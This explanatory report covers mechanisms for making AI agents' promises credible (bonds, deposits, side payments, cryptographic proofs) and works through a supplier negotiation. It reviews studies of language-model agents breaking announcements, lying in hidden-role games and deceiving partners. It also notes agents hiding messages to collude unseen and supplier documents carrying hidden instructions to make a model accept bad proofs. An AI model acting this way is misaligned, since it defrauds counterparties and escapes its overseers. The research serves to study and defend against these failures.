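A court can consider evidence that a smart contract can't, such as an inspector's testimony, but the court needs someone to hold responsible. *The Agent Economy* (2026) points out that nobody can sue an agent and that it faces little consequence for a breach beyond termination. Chan and colleagues propose linking agents to identifiable people or companies. A trusted intermediary could keep the owner's name private and reveal it only for a legitimate claim, much as internet providers identify customers in criminal investigations.

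### A bond for damage

In *Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) built a system of deposits for accidental damage. Suppose a company lets an agent delete old records from its database. Before the agent starts, its operator posts a bond and agrees on how to restore the data, what evidence will count and how much to pay for lost records and downtime. If the agent deletes too many records, the system restores what it can from a backup, and the bond covers the remaining loss.

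If the database provider has signed the evidence, or anyone can reproduce it from public data, the bond pays out automatically unless someone objects. If only the operator's own software signed it, the claim goes to an arbitrator. The bond doesn't cover leaked data or irreversible transfers, because the parties can't put a reliable limit on such losses in advance.

In simulated database failures, the blockchain system reduced uncompensated harm by about 50 percentage points compared with permission checks and local repairs alone. Ordinary escrow with the same payment rule achieved the same reduction, but it required the parties to trust one company to hold and release the money.

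Automatic payment depends on someone objecting to false claims. A person who challenges a claim risks a bond of b. If the challenge succeeds, the challenger wins an equal bond from the claimant. Checking costs c either way, so a challenge is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above

1/2 + c/(2b).

With bonds of 100 euros and a checking cost of 10, the challenger has to be more than 55% sure the claim is false to expect a profit. If the bonds are only 10 euros, even a challenger who is certain can't make a profit, so false claims over small sums may go unchallenged unless someone pays people to look for them.

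### Reputation without a lasting name

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) describes reputation as an asset that can serve as collateral. Someone with a good reputation has a reason to behave well even in a one-off deal, because cheating would lose them future business. As *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes, this depends on a lasting identity, because an agent that has cheated could otherwise return under a new name.

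*Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models the choice between keeping a reputation and giving it up for a one-time gain. Suppose an agent with an excellent reputation handles 1,000 euros of clients' money each month. It earns 50 euros in fees, could steal 800, and would have to spend 50 to start again under a new name. Stealing would net 750 euros that month, 700 more than honest work. If the agent earned nothing while it rebuilt its reputation, stealing would pay as long as rebuilding took less than 14 months.

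A better reputation gives an agent more to lose, but it also leads clients to trust the agent with more money that it could steal. Clients who rely on reputation alone may therefore give an agent the most money when it has the most to gain by disappearing.

A deposit reduces the temptation. Gatta and colleagues calculate how large it has to be if the agent cares only about the current month. In their formula, v is the amount of money the agent handles when its reputation is at its best, θ is the share it can steal, f is its fee rate, and R is the cost of starting again. Tying up each euro of the deposit costs the agent a. Leaving out the cost of doing good work, stealing stops being profitable when the deposit exceeds this share of the money handled:

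(θ − f − R/v)/(1 − a).

If a is 2%, the agent in the example needs a deposit of about 714 euros. After losing the deposit and paying to start again, a thief would have about 36 euros left. An honest agent would also keep about 36 euros, because it would pay 14 of its 50 euros in fees on the deposit. An agent that values its future business needs a smaller deposit, but a deposit large enough to deter the least patient agents is expensive for all the honest ones.

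A permanent record solves this problem only if it identifies the person behind the agent. Gatta and colleagues describe ERC-8004, a proposed standard that gives each agent a lasting identifier on the Ethereum blockchain and lets clients attach feedback to it. The standard doesn't require a link to a verified person, so the same owner can register another agent. An owner can also run many agents at once and have them leave positive feedback for one another. Sun and colleagues consider software agents more prone to such fake identities than people are.

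The threat of a fine also may not deter the agent itself. People usually care about losing money, but Chan and colleagues doubt that a language model will reliably take such threats into account, even though it can read about them. The fine still gives the owner a reason to choose and supervise the agent carefully. And unlike a bad review or a lawsuit, a deposit works even if nobody knows who the owner is, because the enforcer already holds the money.

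Weaker reputations may sometimes help. Schlegel and Sun (2025) point out in *Conditional Recall* that negotiators can drag out bargaining to build a reputation for toughness. An agent that can prove it has forgotten earlier offers can't keep up this tactic.

### When promised payments backfire

Agents that can make binding promises to pay can also use them to manipulate one another. *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms* (Jackson and Wilkie, 2000; journal version 2005) studies players who announce such promises before playing a game.

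In the paper's main example, two players can each pay 5 to contribute to something they share, such as a dataset. One contribution is worth 4 to each player, and a second adds 3. If both contribute, each gains 2. But each does better by leaving the work to the other, so neither contributes.

Jackson and Wilkie show that promises don't fully solve this problem, since no equilibrium with promises reaches the full total of 4 in this game. Suppose each player promises to pay the other player 2 for contributing. Once those promises are made, it is an equilibrium for both to contribute. But if player A expects B to make this promise, A can do better by promising to pay B 1.10 for every contribution, including A's own. Contributing is then too expensive for A, and B contributes because this gives it 0.10 instead of nothing. A gets 2.90 instead of 2, but the total falls from 4 to 3.

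Promises can even spoil a game that already had a good equilibrium. In *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments*, Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025) give an example in which two agents each either yield or go ahead. If A yields and B goes ahead, A gets 1 and B gets 2. If B yields and A goes ahead, A gets 2 and B gets 0. If both go ahead, they collide and each loses 10. A can promise to pay B 20 if A yields and B goes ahead. A would then rather collide than yield to B, so B has to yield. A gets 2 and never pays the 20, but the total falls from 3 to 2. Schelling's house buyer used the same trick when he bet against himself.

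Geffner and colleagues' remedy is to let the agents make only small promises, in rounds that continue only while everyone agrees. In one example, a joint project would give one player a payoff of 10 and the other −3. The first player promises the second another 1 in each of six rounds, which brings their payoffs to 4 and 3. If either player deviates from this plan, the rounds stop and they abandon the project. The limit on each round ensures that no single promise is large enough to change what happens if they stop.

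### Who commits first when one side knows more

*Sender-Receiver Games with Payment Commitments* (Geffner, 2026) adds private information. A sender learns a fact and advises a receiver, who then acts. Before the sender learns the fact, the players can promise to pay each other or to *burn* money (give it up without the other player receiving it), in amounts that depend on the fact and the action.

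Suppose the sender is a seller who will know whether a component suits a buyer. The seller's payoff comes first.

| | Buyer buys | Buyer doesn't buy |
|---|---|---|
| **Component suits the buyer** | 4, 4 | 0, 0 |
| **Component doesn't suit the buyer** | 4, 0 | 0, 2 |

Both cases are equally likely. The seller always wants a sale, so the buyer ignores the advice and buys every time. The seller gets 4 and the buyer 2 on average, for a total of 6. This is the outcome of every equilibrium without promises.

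Now suppose both promise at the same time to burn money if the buyer buys an unsuitable component, the seller 5 and the buyer 12. The seller now has a reason to give honest advice, and the buyer follows it. The buyer's average rises to 3, but the seller's falls to 2. Their total falls to 5, even though nobody burns any money, because an unsuitable sale is worth 4 to the seller, while avoiding it is worth only 2 to the buyer.

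Withdrawing its promise wouldn't help the seller. In this equilibrium, the buyer would then ignore the advice, and the buyer's own promise would make buying too risky. To get the buyer to buy every time, the seller would have to pay it 5 on average, more than the 4 the seller earns from a sale.

The result depends on who commits first.

| Order of promises | Lowest total in this game | Does every game of this kind have an equilibrium with the highest possible total? |
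|---|---|---|
| Both at once | 5 or less | No |
| Seller first | 6 | No |
| Buyer first | 2 | Yes |

If the seller commits first, the total is never lower than the best total possible when the buyer always takes the same action. If the buyer commits first, the players can always reach the highest possible total, but they may end up with a very low one. Letting the seller commit first therefore seems safer for agents that can't agree beforehand on which equilibrium to play.

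The promises make the seller's advice truthful, so the lower total in the example isn't a failure of honesty. If the only goal is to prevent deception, the promises succeed. Whether the buyer's gain is worth the seller's larger loss is a separate question.

Geffner assumes that someone can always verify the fact afterwards and enforce the promises. Without its promise, the seller would earn 4 by recommending an unsuitable component. If an inspector could prove that the component was unsuitable only half the time, the seller would have to promise to burn more than 8, instead of 5, for its advice to remain credible.

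## How language-model agents act with and without binding promises

The calculations behind deposits and side payments assume that agents work out which action benefits them most and take it. Language models may not do this, and they may keep promises that theory predicts they will break. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 tested both unenforced promises and binding agreements, but rarely in the same setting.

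### Announcements the agents didn't write

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, tested nine models on six well-known games. In one of them, the diner's dilemma, a group splits a restaurant bill equally. An expensive dish is worth $10 to the person eating it and costs $8, while a cheap one is worth $5 and costs $2. If five diners all order the cheap dish, each comes out $3 ahead. If they all order the expensive one, each comes out $2 ahead. But if only one diner orders the expensive dish, that diner comes out $6.80 ahead, because the others pay most of the extra cost.

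The researchers wrote the announcements themselves. Each model read the rules and the actions that it and the other players had supposedly announced, then chose its real action in private. The researchers tested every combination of announcements for groups of three, four and five, asked each model five times and counted its most common answer. On average, the models departed from their announcements in 56.6% of cases. The rate ranged from 29.4% for Qwen3-30B to 68.2% for Gemini 3 Flash.

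A model may have a high rate without having set out to break its word. If a model ignored its announcement, and every possible announcement came up equally often, it would depart from the announcement half the time in the three games with two actions and five times in six in the three games with six actions. The average across the six games would be two thirds, which matches GPT-5-mini's rate of 66.7% for every group size.

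How often the models departed from their announced actions also depended on who would benefit. In the volunteer's dilemma, a volunteer gets nothing and everyone else gets $1, but if nobody volunteers, everyone loses $5. If two players have announced that they will volunteer, one can back out and gain $1 without hurting the others. When a departure like this could help the model without harming the group, the models made it 72.9% of the time. When they could gain at the group's expense, they did so 38.4% of the time. They also made sacrifices for the group in 27.7% of the cases that allowed it.

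Shi and colleagues had another model grade the reasoning behind 20,428 broken promises. For most of the nine models, the reasoning usually showed little or no sign that the model had noticed it was breaking a promise. But the prompt asked only for brief reasoning, so a model could have noticed the conflict without mentioning it.

These departures also don't count as broken promises in the sense used here, which requires that another party relied on the announcement. The other players existed only as text in a prompt, so no one relied on it. The experiment shows that attributing an announcement to a model does little to constrain it, but it doesn't measure how often models deceive a real partner.

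### Promises of their own

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, let agents make their own announcements to one another. Groups of five agents played the same six games for ten rounds, using GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.6. Each round had four stages:

1. Each agent privately wrote down what it planned to do and what it would announce.
2. The agents made their announcements in turn, each seeing the earlier ones.
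3. Each agent read all the announcements and privately chose its action.
4. The agents saw what everyone had done and rated how far they trusted each of the others.

Agents broke their announcements much more often in some games than in others. In groups using a single model, Claude's rate ranged from 0% to 61.9% and Llama's from 10.2% to 98.6%. GPT-5.2 broke 96.7% of its announcements in the diner's dilemma but only 15.3% in a game where everyone's reward depends on the least effort any player makes. If all players in that game promise the same effort, none gains by doing less while the others keep their word.

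In the conditions with the most broken announcements, the agents had already written down the mismatch between announcement and action in their private plans more than 90% of the time. This suggests that the silence in the one-shot games came partly from the prompts. The planning prompt asked for an action and an announcement separately, which may also have suggested to the models that the two could differ.

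Broken announcements didn't always hurt anyone. Llama agents playing the diner's dilemma among themselves broke 98.4% of their announcements by announcing the expensive dish and then ordering the cheap one. They averaged $2.99 each, just under the highest payoff that all players can receive equally. The GPT-5.2 agents all ordered the expensive dish and got $2 each.

Honest announcements didn't always bring cooperation. When one Claude agent joined four GPT-5.2 agents, nearly all of them announced the cheap dish in the first round and ordered the expensive one. By the fourth round, they all truthfully announced the expensive dish. Their trust ratings rose from about 1.3 to 4 out of 5, while their payoffs stayed at $2.

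Agents that took others' announcements seriously had the most to lose. In the diner's dilemma, one Llama agent playing with four GPT-5.2 agents averaged $0.82, while the others averaged $2.37. With four Claude agents, it averaged $0.02 and they averaged $2.62. These averages would result if the other agents always ordered the expensive dish and Llama ordered the cheap one in about 31% of rounds with GPT-5.2 and 52% with Claude. Llama did even worse when it announced last, after hearing all the other announcements.

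The gaps lasted for all ten rounds, although Llama saw every announcement and every order, the same information a tamper-proof log would have given it. An agent that keeps trusting partners despite a visible record of broken promises needs a mechanism that uses the record, such as a rule against dealing with them or a deposit that they forfeit.

### When talk seems to help

Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, seem to have found the opposite. They had pairs of agents, built on four small open-weight models, play four two-action games for ten rounds. Without messages, the agents changed their action from one round to the next 63.8% of the time. When each could send a short, non-binding message before acting, the figure fell to 18.9%. Messages made play steadier in 71 of 96 combinations of model, game and story, and less steady in five.

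But an agent's steadiness doesn't show whether it keeps its promises. An agent that promised to cooperate in every round and always defected would be perfectly steady. One that alternated between cooperating and defecting, but announced each action truthfully, would look completely unstable despite keeping every promise. The instructions also told agents not to disclose their actions or strategy in their messages, so they made few promises.

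Payoffs rose when agents could send messages. In the prisoner's dilemma, where mutual cooperation pays 3 and mutual defection pays 1, the average went from 2.34 to 2.74. Some of this improvement came from agents no longer alternating between their two actions in every round. Without messages, most agents using two of the models did this, even in a game where one action was always better.

Some of the effect may not have come from what the partner said. The researchers replayed decisions with different text inserted before the choice. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the partner's real message reduced the expected rate of changes by 12.9 percentage points. Unrelated sentences, including a statement that the sky is blue, reduced it by 7.4 points. When the researchers presented the same sentences as the partner's message, the rate rose by 8.2 points.

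Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026), in *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, measured promise-keeping more directly. They used one model, Gemma 3 12B, in a 30-round prisoner's dilemma where each chosen action had a 10% chance of flipping by accident. Agents told only to maximize their own payoff broke 1.1% of their promises to cooperate. Those told not to deceive broke none, and those told to deceive broke 84%.

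Exchanging messages helped agents that had not been told to deceive recover from accidental defections. After both agents had defected, a payoff-maximizing agent returned to cooperation 22% of the time with messages and 9% without them. However, agents told to deceive could pass off a deliberate defection as an accident.

Talk also helped deceivers in a four-player game where each player could harvest shared apples or do the cleaning that kept them growing. When one deceptive agent played with three agents told not to deceive, allowing messages raised the deceiver's earnings from 3.76 to 7.13 per round and lowered each of the others' from 2.14 to 1.38. In 43.1% of the rounds in which deceptive agents harvested, they had promised to clean. A victim in the two-player game could retaliate by defecting, but a victim who stopped cleaning in this game would also have hurt the innocent players.

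Differences in design could explain much of the contrast between these results. The one-shot games gave models no reason to protect their reputation, and the models hadn't chosen their announcements. But repetition and self-written promises are not enough to make agents keep their word, since GPT-5.2 agents kept breaking their own promises for ten rounds in the diner's dilemma. Those agents played in groups of five, where nobody could punish one diner without raising everyone's bill. Gemma agents in the prisoner's dilemma faced a single partner, and they wrote each message after choosing an action, so an honest agent only had to report its choice. None of the experiments changed these features one at a time, so the importance of each is uncertain.

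### False reports under a rule that nobody enforces

These experiments have focused more on announced actions than on hidden facts. In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) gave models a made-up transcript of a game with hidden roles. Each model held the secret role of fascist leader, and the other players demanded to know which side it was on. A rule banned lying, but the next president could pardon anyone who broke it. All 38 models lied about their role at least once.

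The researchers ran between 2 and 30 trials per model, too few to establish how often each one lies. Lying is also the normal way to win such a game. Still, the rule was not a reliable safeguard, because a player that lied and won could expect to be pardoned.

*Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues, 2026) describes a resource game in which agents declared whom they would attack next. Some misstated their plans even without permission to lie. Explicit permission led mainly to more bluffing and diversion, not more direct betrayal.

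### Letting agents write binding agreements

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, compared several ways of making cooperation worthwhile. They used the prisoner's dilemma and three other games in which self-interest leads to a poor result for everyone:

- In the *public goods game*, three players decide whether to contribute to a pool that grows by half and is then split equally.
- In the *traveler's dilemma*, two sellers set prices and the cheaper one gains at the other's expense, so each wants to undercut the other.
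- In the *trust game*, one player decides whether to invest more money with another, who decides whether to share the returns.

The researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. They matched the models in every combination and told each to maximize its own points. Without a mechanism, nearly all the models defected almost every time. Only GPT-4o, the oldest, often cooperated.

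Two of the mechanisms relied on binding arrangements. A *mediator* is a program that follows a public plan and acts for any player who delegates to it. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, it could cooperate for both players if both delegate, and defect for a player who delegates alone. The mediator resembles Tennenholtz's program that cooperates only with a copy of itself, but the players don't need to read each other's code.

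A *contract* changes the payoffs by requiring payments between the players. In the study's prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Suppose both accept a contract under which a defector pays the other player 2. Defecting against a cooperator now yields 3 − 2 = 1, less than the 2 from cooperating. Cooperating with a defector yields 0 + 2 = 2, more than the 1 from mutual defection, where the payments cancel. Each player therefore does better by cooperating, whatever the other does.

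The agents designed these arrangements themselves. Each agent proposed a mediator or contract, and all the agents voted for the proposals they approved of. Ties were broken at random. Each agent then decided whether to use the winning proposal, by delegating to the mediator or accepting the contract, and played the game.

The table shows average payoffs, scaled so that 0 is the result when everyone defects and 1 is the result when everyone cooperates. The last column comes from a simulation in which users gradually move to the models that earn more.

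| Mechanism | Average payoff | After users move to better-scoring models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, showing a partner's recent games | 0.32 | not calculated |
| Reputation, also showing the games of earlier partners | 0.23 | not calculated |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The averages for repetition, mediation and contracts have margins of about 0.14, 0.08 and 0.04, so their ranking is less certain than their advantage over having no mechanism. All three produced almost the same result once the population adapted. Repetition achieved this without a binding agreement, but the agents needed to know that they would probably meet again.

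Models differed in how well they used the arrangements. GPT-4o averaged only 0.24 under mediation, partly because it often failed to delegate. Gemini without reasoning averaged 1.14 under contracts, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, because contracts can also transfer money between players. One well-designed proposal was often enough for a group, even if some members drafted poorly, and agents usually accepted the winning contract.

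The contracts that models proposed were less reliable in the trust game, where the two players have different roles. For most models, only 50% to 67% of these contracts would have made cooperation at least as good as defection in every case, compared with 81% to 94% of those proposed for the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game.

Reputation did worst, although the records were accurate and every agent could read them. Models cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no history. Adding the records of earlier partners didn't help. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that models handle long histories poorly. A trusted log might therefore achieve little if agents must interpret it themselves.

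### From visible actions to hidden facts

CoopEval shows that language models can often draft and accept useful agreements when they know all the payoffs and enforcement is perfect. It doesn't show how much better a contract works than an unenforced promise, because the agents in the condition without a mechanism couldn't talk to each other. In theory, neither talk nor committing first can solve these games. But Gemma agents kept most of their promises in a prisoner's dilemma, so a fair comparison would need a condition where agents can talk but their promises aren't enforced.

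Enforcement was also free and certain. If some defections went undetected, contract payments would need to be larger, as would deposits.

When information is hidden, a payment of 2 might not persuade a player to cooperate if cooperating costs it more than the other player realizes. A player with ordinary costs could also claim to have high ones to demand better terms, and the claim would go unchecked under a contract that depends only on actions. CoopEval's agents did not face these problems because each could see everyone's payoffs.

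### A test with seals and proofs

None of these experiments let agents seal a choice or prove a hidden fact. The component sale from Geffner's work on payment promises would be a good game for testing proofs. In that game, the seller knows whether the component suits the buyer but wants a sale either way, so in theory the buyer ignores the seller's advice and always buys.

If the seller can prove that a component is suitable, and the buyer buys only with proof, the buyer's average payoff rises from 2 to 3, while the seller's falls from 4 to 2. But the old outcome, in which the buyer always buys, is still an equilibrium, because the seller then has no need to prove anything. The experiment would therefore test whether buying agents learn to insist on proof.

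It could compare four conditions:

- The seller can only talk.
- The seller can attach a "verified" label that proves nothing.
- The seller can attach a proof, and a separate program rejects false ones.
- The seller can attach a proof, but the buying agent has to decide whether to run the check.

The empty label matters because even unrelated text changed how models played in Lorè and colleagues' experiment. If the label worked as well as a real proof, the buyers would be responding to the wording rather than the evidence. In the last condition, the researchers could insert forged proofs to see whether buyers notice them. They could also let the seller make claims that no proof covers, such as a delivery date, to see whether it deceives buyers about those instead.

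Researchers could test sealed choices in the prisoner's dilemma with accidents. Each agent would seal its action before the game program decided whether to flip it, and the program would apply any flip to the sealed action. Opening the seal afterwards would show whether a defection was deliberate. Partners could then forgive real accidents, and agents told to deceive could no longer pass off deliberate defections as accidents. In the game about cleaning and harvesting, sealed choices would also identify the deceiver, but the other agents would still need a way to punish it without letting the apples die.

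## A supplier negotiation checked step by step

A single purchase can involve a hidden price, several private facts and a promise to deliver, so it may need most of these tools at once. CCTI's *Trust infrastructure for AI agents* gives an example. (CCTI is the Centre for Cryptographic Trust Infrastructure, a research centre founded in 2026.) A manufacturer's agent is looking for a new component supplier. An unknown supplier's agent replies that the supplier's product fits the requirements, its production emits little carbon and its finances are sound. The manufacturer's agent can't check these claims because the supplier keeps its internal records secret. The supplier also can't tell whether the manufacturer is a serious buyer.

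Companies now rely on human auditors, which CCTI considers too slow and expensive for agents negotiating at scale. It hypothesizes that cryptographic proofs would let agents reach agreements they otherwise couldn't.

Suppose the order is for 1,000 steel brackets. Each is worth 50 euros to the manufacturer and costs the supplier 44 euros to make from low-carbon steel, so the two companies would gain 6,000 euros in total from the deal. If a factory inspection costs 7,000 euros, it isn't worth paying for, and the manufacturer will probably stay with a supplier it knows. Proofs costing 200 euros could save the deal. Suppose also the manufacturer has set a secret maximum price of 47 euros per bracket.

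### First contact

Each agent first shows which company it acts for. Kleppmann (2026), in *Announcing the Centre for Cryptographic Trust Infrastructure (CCTI)*, notes that government websites can attest to a company's identity and that certification bodies can issue digital certificates. The agents sign their messages with keys tied to these identities and put hashes of the messages in a shared log.

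The manufacturer's agent then lists exactly what the supplier has to prove. If the supplier chose the statements, it could choose only flattering ones.

Neither side has sealed a price or paid a deposit yet, so each has little to lose by misrepresenting itself. A rival could register a real company and pose as a manufacturer to learn about the supplier's business. Likewise, the supplier's registration doesn't show that it has a factory.

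### Proving where the steel came from

Kleppmann, a Cambridge computer scientist and one of CCTI's founders, uses low-carbon steel as an example of something that is hard to prove. Testing a sample may reveal the production process, but not how much carbon went into the hydrogen and electricity. Kleppmann proposes to infer this from the company's purchases:

1. The supplier downloads its bank transactions and uses a tool such as TLSNotary to prove that they came from the bank's website.
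2. It matches each payment to a digital invoice that includes product and emissions data.
3. The companies that sold it hydrogen and electricity provide similar proofs about their own products.
4. A zero-knowledge proof combines these records to show that the supplier bought no coke, the coal product used in blast furnaces, but did buy plenty of green hydrogen and renewable electricity.

The manufacturer learns this without seeing the supplier's accounts. The supplier must also prove that it isn't reselling high-emission steel from another producer. Comparing its hydrogen purchases with its steel sales would help. If the supplier bought enough hydrogen for 600 tonnes of steel but sold 1,000 tonnes, the other 400 must have come from somewhere else.

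The supplier could still hide a second bank account or have a sister company buy the coke, because the proof covers only the records that go into it. An auditor could confirm the list of accounts once a year, which would cost less than auditing every deal.

The other two claims need simpler evidence. An independent laboratory can test the brackets, sign the reports and log every test. For its finances, the supplier can prove that its bank balance stayed above 100,000 euros all year. A proof of today's balance would be weaker, because the supplier could borrow the money for a day. But even the year-long proof doesn't rule out a large debt due next month.

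Kleppmann and a doctoral student have already designed a system that lets a data centre prove to each customer how much carbon its computing produced. To simplify the problem, they counted only emissions from electricity, not those from making the hardware. A proof about brackets would have to cover more sources of emissions.

### Agreeing on a price

The manufacturer's agent commits to its maximum of 47 euros and logs the commitment. It also proves that the sealed maximum is at least 40 euros, so the supplier knows it isn't absurdly low. The supplier then commits to the lowest price it would accept.

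Both agents open their commitments to a small program in a trusted execution environment, run by a cloud company with no stake in the deal. If the supplier's figure is 47 or less, the program announces a sale at 47. Otherwise it reports only that there is no deal. An agent that refuses to open its commitment loses a deposit.

This is Goethe's scheme with the roles reversed, so the supplier does best by submitting its true minimum of 44. The manufacturer never sees this figure, so it can't lower its maximum in response. Each side gains 3 euros per bracket.

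The manufacturer could still narrow down the supplier's minimum through repeated attempts. For example, it could seal 40, fail to get a deal, and return under another company's name with 42. The supplier could charge a fee for each attempt, but this would also discourage honest buyers.

### Payment and delivery

The manufacturer puts 47,000 euros in escrow to show that it can pay. The supplier posts a deposit to deter it from using ordinary steel, which would save it 5 euros per bracket, or 5,000 euros on the whole order. Suppose the supplier would keep this saving even if the manufacturer discovered the substitution after paying. The deposit could then be smaller if the manufacturer had better evidence about the steel. If the manufacturer could prove half of all substitutions, the deposit would have to exceed 10,000 euros. If it could prove only one in ten, the deposit would have to exceed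 50,000 euros, which is more than the price of the order.

When the brackets leave the factory, the supplier logs their batch numbers and the carrier signs a receipt. The manufacturer tests a random sample on arrival, and the escrow service then releases the payment.

The carrier's receipt shows that it collected 1,000 brackets, but not that they were made from the steel described in the proofs. The manufacturer can cheat at this stage too, by replacing good brackets with defective ones and claiming the deposit. An independent inspector who took the sample as the truck arrived would make both kinds of substitution harder.

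### The tools and the four forms of deception

The table shows how each tool would affect the four forms of deception in this deal. It leaves out deposits, which don't detect anything but can make conduct costly if another tool would expose it.

| | Hash commitment | Zero-knowledge proof | Attested program | Shared log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Switching:** the manufacturer lowers its maximum after learning the supplier's price | Prevented, if refusing to open counts as a loss | Prevented, even if the maximum stays secret | Prevented, if the program holds the price | Exposed afterwards |
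| **False report:** the supplier describes ordinary steel as low-carbon | Untouched | Prevented, if the source data are true and complete | Prevented, if the source data are true and complete | Exposed afterwards, if other evidence turns up |
| **Broken promise:** the manufacturer doesn't pay, or the supplier ships different steel | Untouched | Untouched | Prevented for the payment, untouched for the steel | Exposed afterwards, if someone finds out what arrived |
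| **Selective disclosure:** the supplier sends only its good test reports | Untouched | Untouched, unless the manufacturer chooses the statement | Prevented, if the program must send every report | Exposed afterwards, if the laboratory logs every test |

Most of the protection depends on conditions that the tools can't guarantee. The manufacturer could still be misled in some ways even if every check passes.

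### What passes every check

Suppose the supplier makes 200 tonnes of low-carbon steel and 800 tonnes of ordinary steel a year. It could sell the low-carbon steel to customers who ask for proof and the rest to those who don't. Every proof would be true, but a manufacturer would be wrong to conclude that the whole company had a low carbon footprint. If the supplier would have made the 200 tonnes anyway, the order might not reduce emissions.

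Audits of private AI models have a similar weakness. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) describes an insurance company that commits to its model during an audit and later proves that its decisions come from that model. The commitment prevents the company from switching models after the audit. But in the paper's workflow, the company sees the audit data before it commits, so it could build a model that does well on that data but treats real customers differently.

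**Forged measurements** can also pass. Even if a sensor signs its readings with a key that nobody can extract, the supplier could attach the sensor to a different furnace. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds CCTI, regards this as an open problem. Its *Scaling Trust Call for proposals* (2026) asks how an agent can verify that a sensor reading is authentic or that a manufacturing process happened as claimed. It invites work on tamper-resistant sensors and on *physically unclonable functions*, which identify an object by tiny random differences from its manufacture. If someone recorded these differences for each bracket at the factory, the manufacturer could check that it had received the same brackets, but it would still have to trust that whoever recorded the differences was at the right production line.

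**Actions outside the protocol** leave no trace in it. The supplier could bribe the manufacturer's purchasing manager to set a higher maximum price, or two suppliers could agree on their prices by phone. Agents might not need a separate channel to collude. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues warn that agents can hide messages in ordinary-looking communication, and that an observer who sees every message may be unable to tell. A log could therefore record all of the collusion without anyone being able to recognize it.

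One owner can use several agents to create the appearance of competition. Suppose the manufacturer asks three suppliers for quotes and takes the lowest. A single owner could run all three agents, submit validly signed quotes of 49, 49.50 and 50 euros, and win at 49 even though its costs are 44.

*Anonymous Credentials for Trustless Agents (ACTA)* proposes a partial remedy that uses *nullifiers*. In such a scheme, an agent typically computes a nullifier from the secret in its credential and the name of the auction. If two agents use the same credential in one auction, the same nullifier appears twice, but nobody learns whose credential it is. This wouldn't stop an owner who had registered three companies and obtained a credential for each, so the issuer would have to check who ultimately owned the companies.

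**Harm to outsiders** may not come up. Both companies could keep every promise while the factory polluted a river, because neither asked for a proof about the river. ARIA's *Scaling Trust Programme Thesis* (2026) suggests that agents could bring affected people into such deals. In its example, a delivery vehicle's agent pays residents' agents for the pollution it causes on their street. But the residents would need their own agents and some right to refuse or demand payment.

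The thesis warns that making the physical world easier to verify could lead to new forms of surveillance. For example, sensors that record how the supplier makes its steel might also record when each employee works. The thesis also warns that agents that know cryptography could collude against humans.

### When someone else controls the agent's inputs

These checks work only if the manufacturer's agent receives the real proofs and its checking software gives the right answer. *Making Credible Deals With AI* (Potham, 2026) considers an agent that can't count on this. A developer wants to make a deal with an AI system that may be secretly pursuing its own goals. The developer might offer to donate to a cause the AI favours if the AI reveals those goals.

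Because the developer controls the AI's training data, its tool results and the context in which it runs, the developer could fabricate the website of a foundation that claims to guarantee such deals, or a PDF of a signed contract. The AI would also have reason to be suspicious. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* points out that people routinely lie to AI systems to test them. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* says AIs are in "a very vulnerable epistemic position" because humans control so much of what they remember and perceive.

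Cryptography alone doesn't solve this problem. To check a signature, an agent needs the signer's real public key and a way to do the calculation. Someone who controls the agent's inputs can give it a false key or make the checking tool return "valid" every time. An agent that did the arithmetic itself could still have the wrong key, and one that remembered the key from training would have to trust the training data. If a test and a real deal give the agent identical inputs, it can't tell them apart by any calculation on those inputs.

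The agent therefore needs evidence that is impossible or impractical for the other side to fake. Potham proposes several mechanisms, most of them for AI systems that run on the developer's computers. Smart contracts and escrow could also work for an AI outside the developer's control, which might check the contract through several independent services. Potham has only medium confidence in the overall framework and is unsure how well the mechanisms resist tampering.

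The manufacturer's agent is in a better position, because its owner controls most of its inputs and wants the checks to be right. But the supplier's documents could contain hidden instructions for the model to accept a bad proof. The manufacturer should therefore have a separate program check the proofs, using keys installed in advance, and block the payment if a check fails. If the agents meet on a platform that earns a commission on each sale, the manufacturer has a reason to run this program off the platform.

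### What agents can use today

The common protocols for connecting agents don't yet cover most of this deal. MCP and Agent2Agent have no standard field for proofs, and the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group that promotes protected hardware, notes that authentication in MCP is optional. The supplier's agent may be able to connect without proving its identity unless the manufacturer requires authentication.

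Payments have advanced further. A *payment mandate* is a signed record of what a person or company has authorized an agent to buy. Andrew Shikiar heads the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops login standards. In *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (World Economic Forum, 2026), he argues that every agent needs a verifiable identity, limits set by a human, and a way for that human to withdraw permission. He cites Google's Agent Payments Protocol and Mastercard's Verifiable Intent as early contributions to such standards. Mastercard's Agent Pay platform already lets agents make purchases in areas such as travel and retail.

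A mandate could show the supplier that the manufacturer had authorized its agent to buy the brackets, but it wouldn't prove anything about the steel. If the mandate has a limit of 47,000 euros for 1,000 brackets and the supplier can read it, the supplier also learns the manufacturer's secret maximum price. The agent should show the limit only to the bank, or prove in zero knowledge that the agreed price is within the limit.

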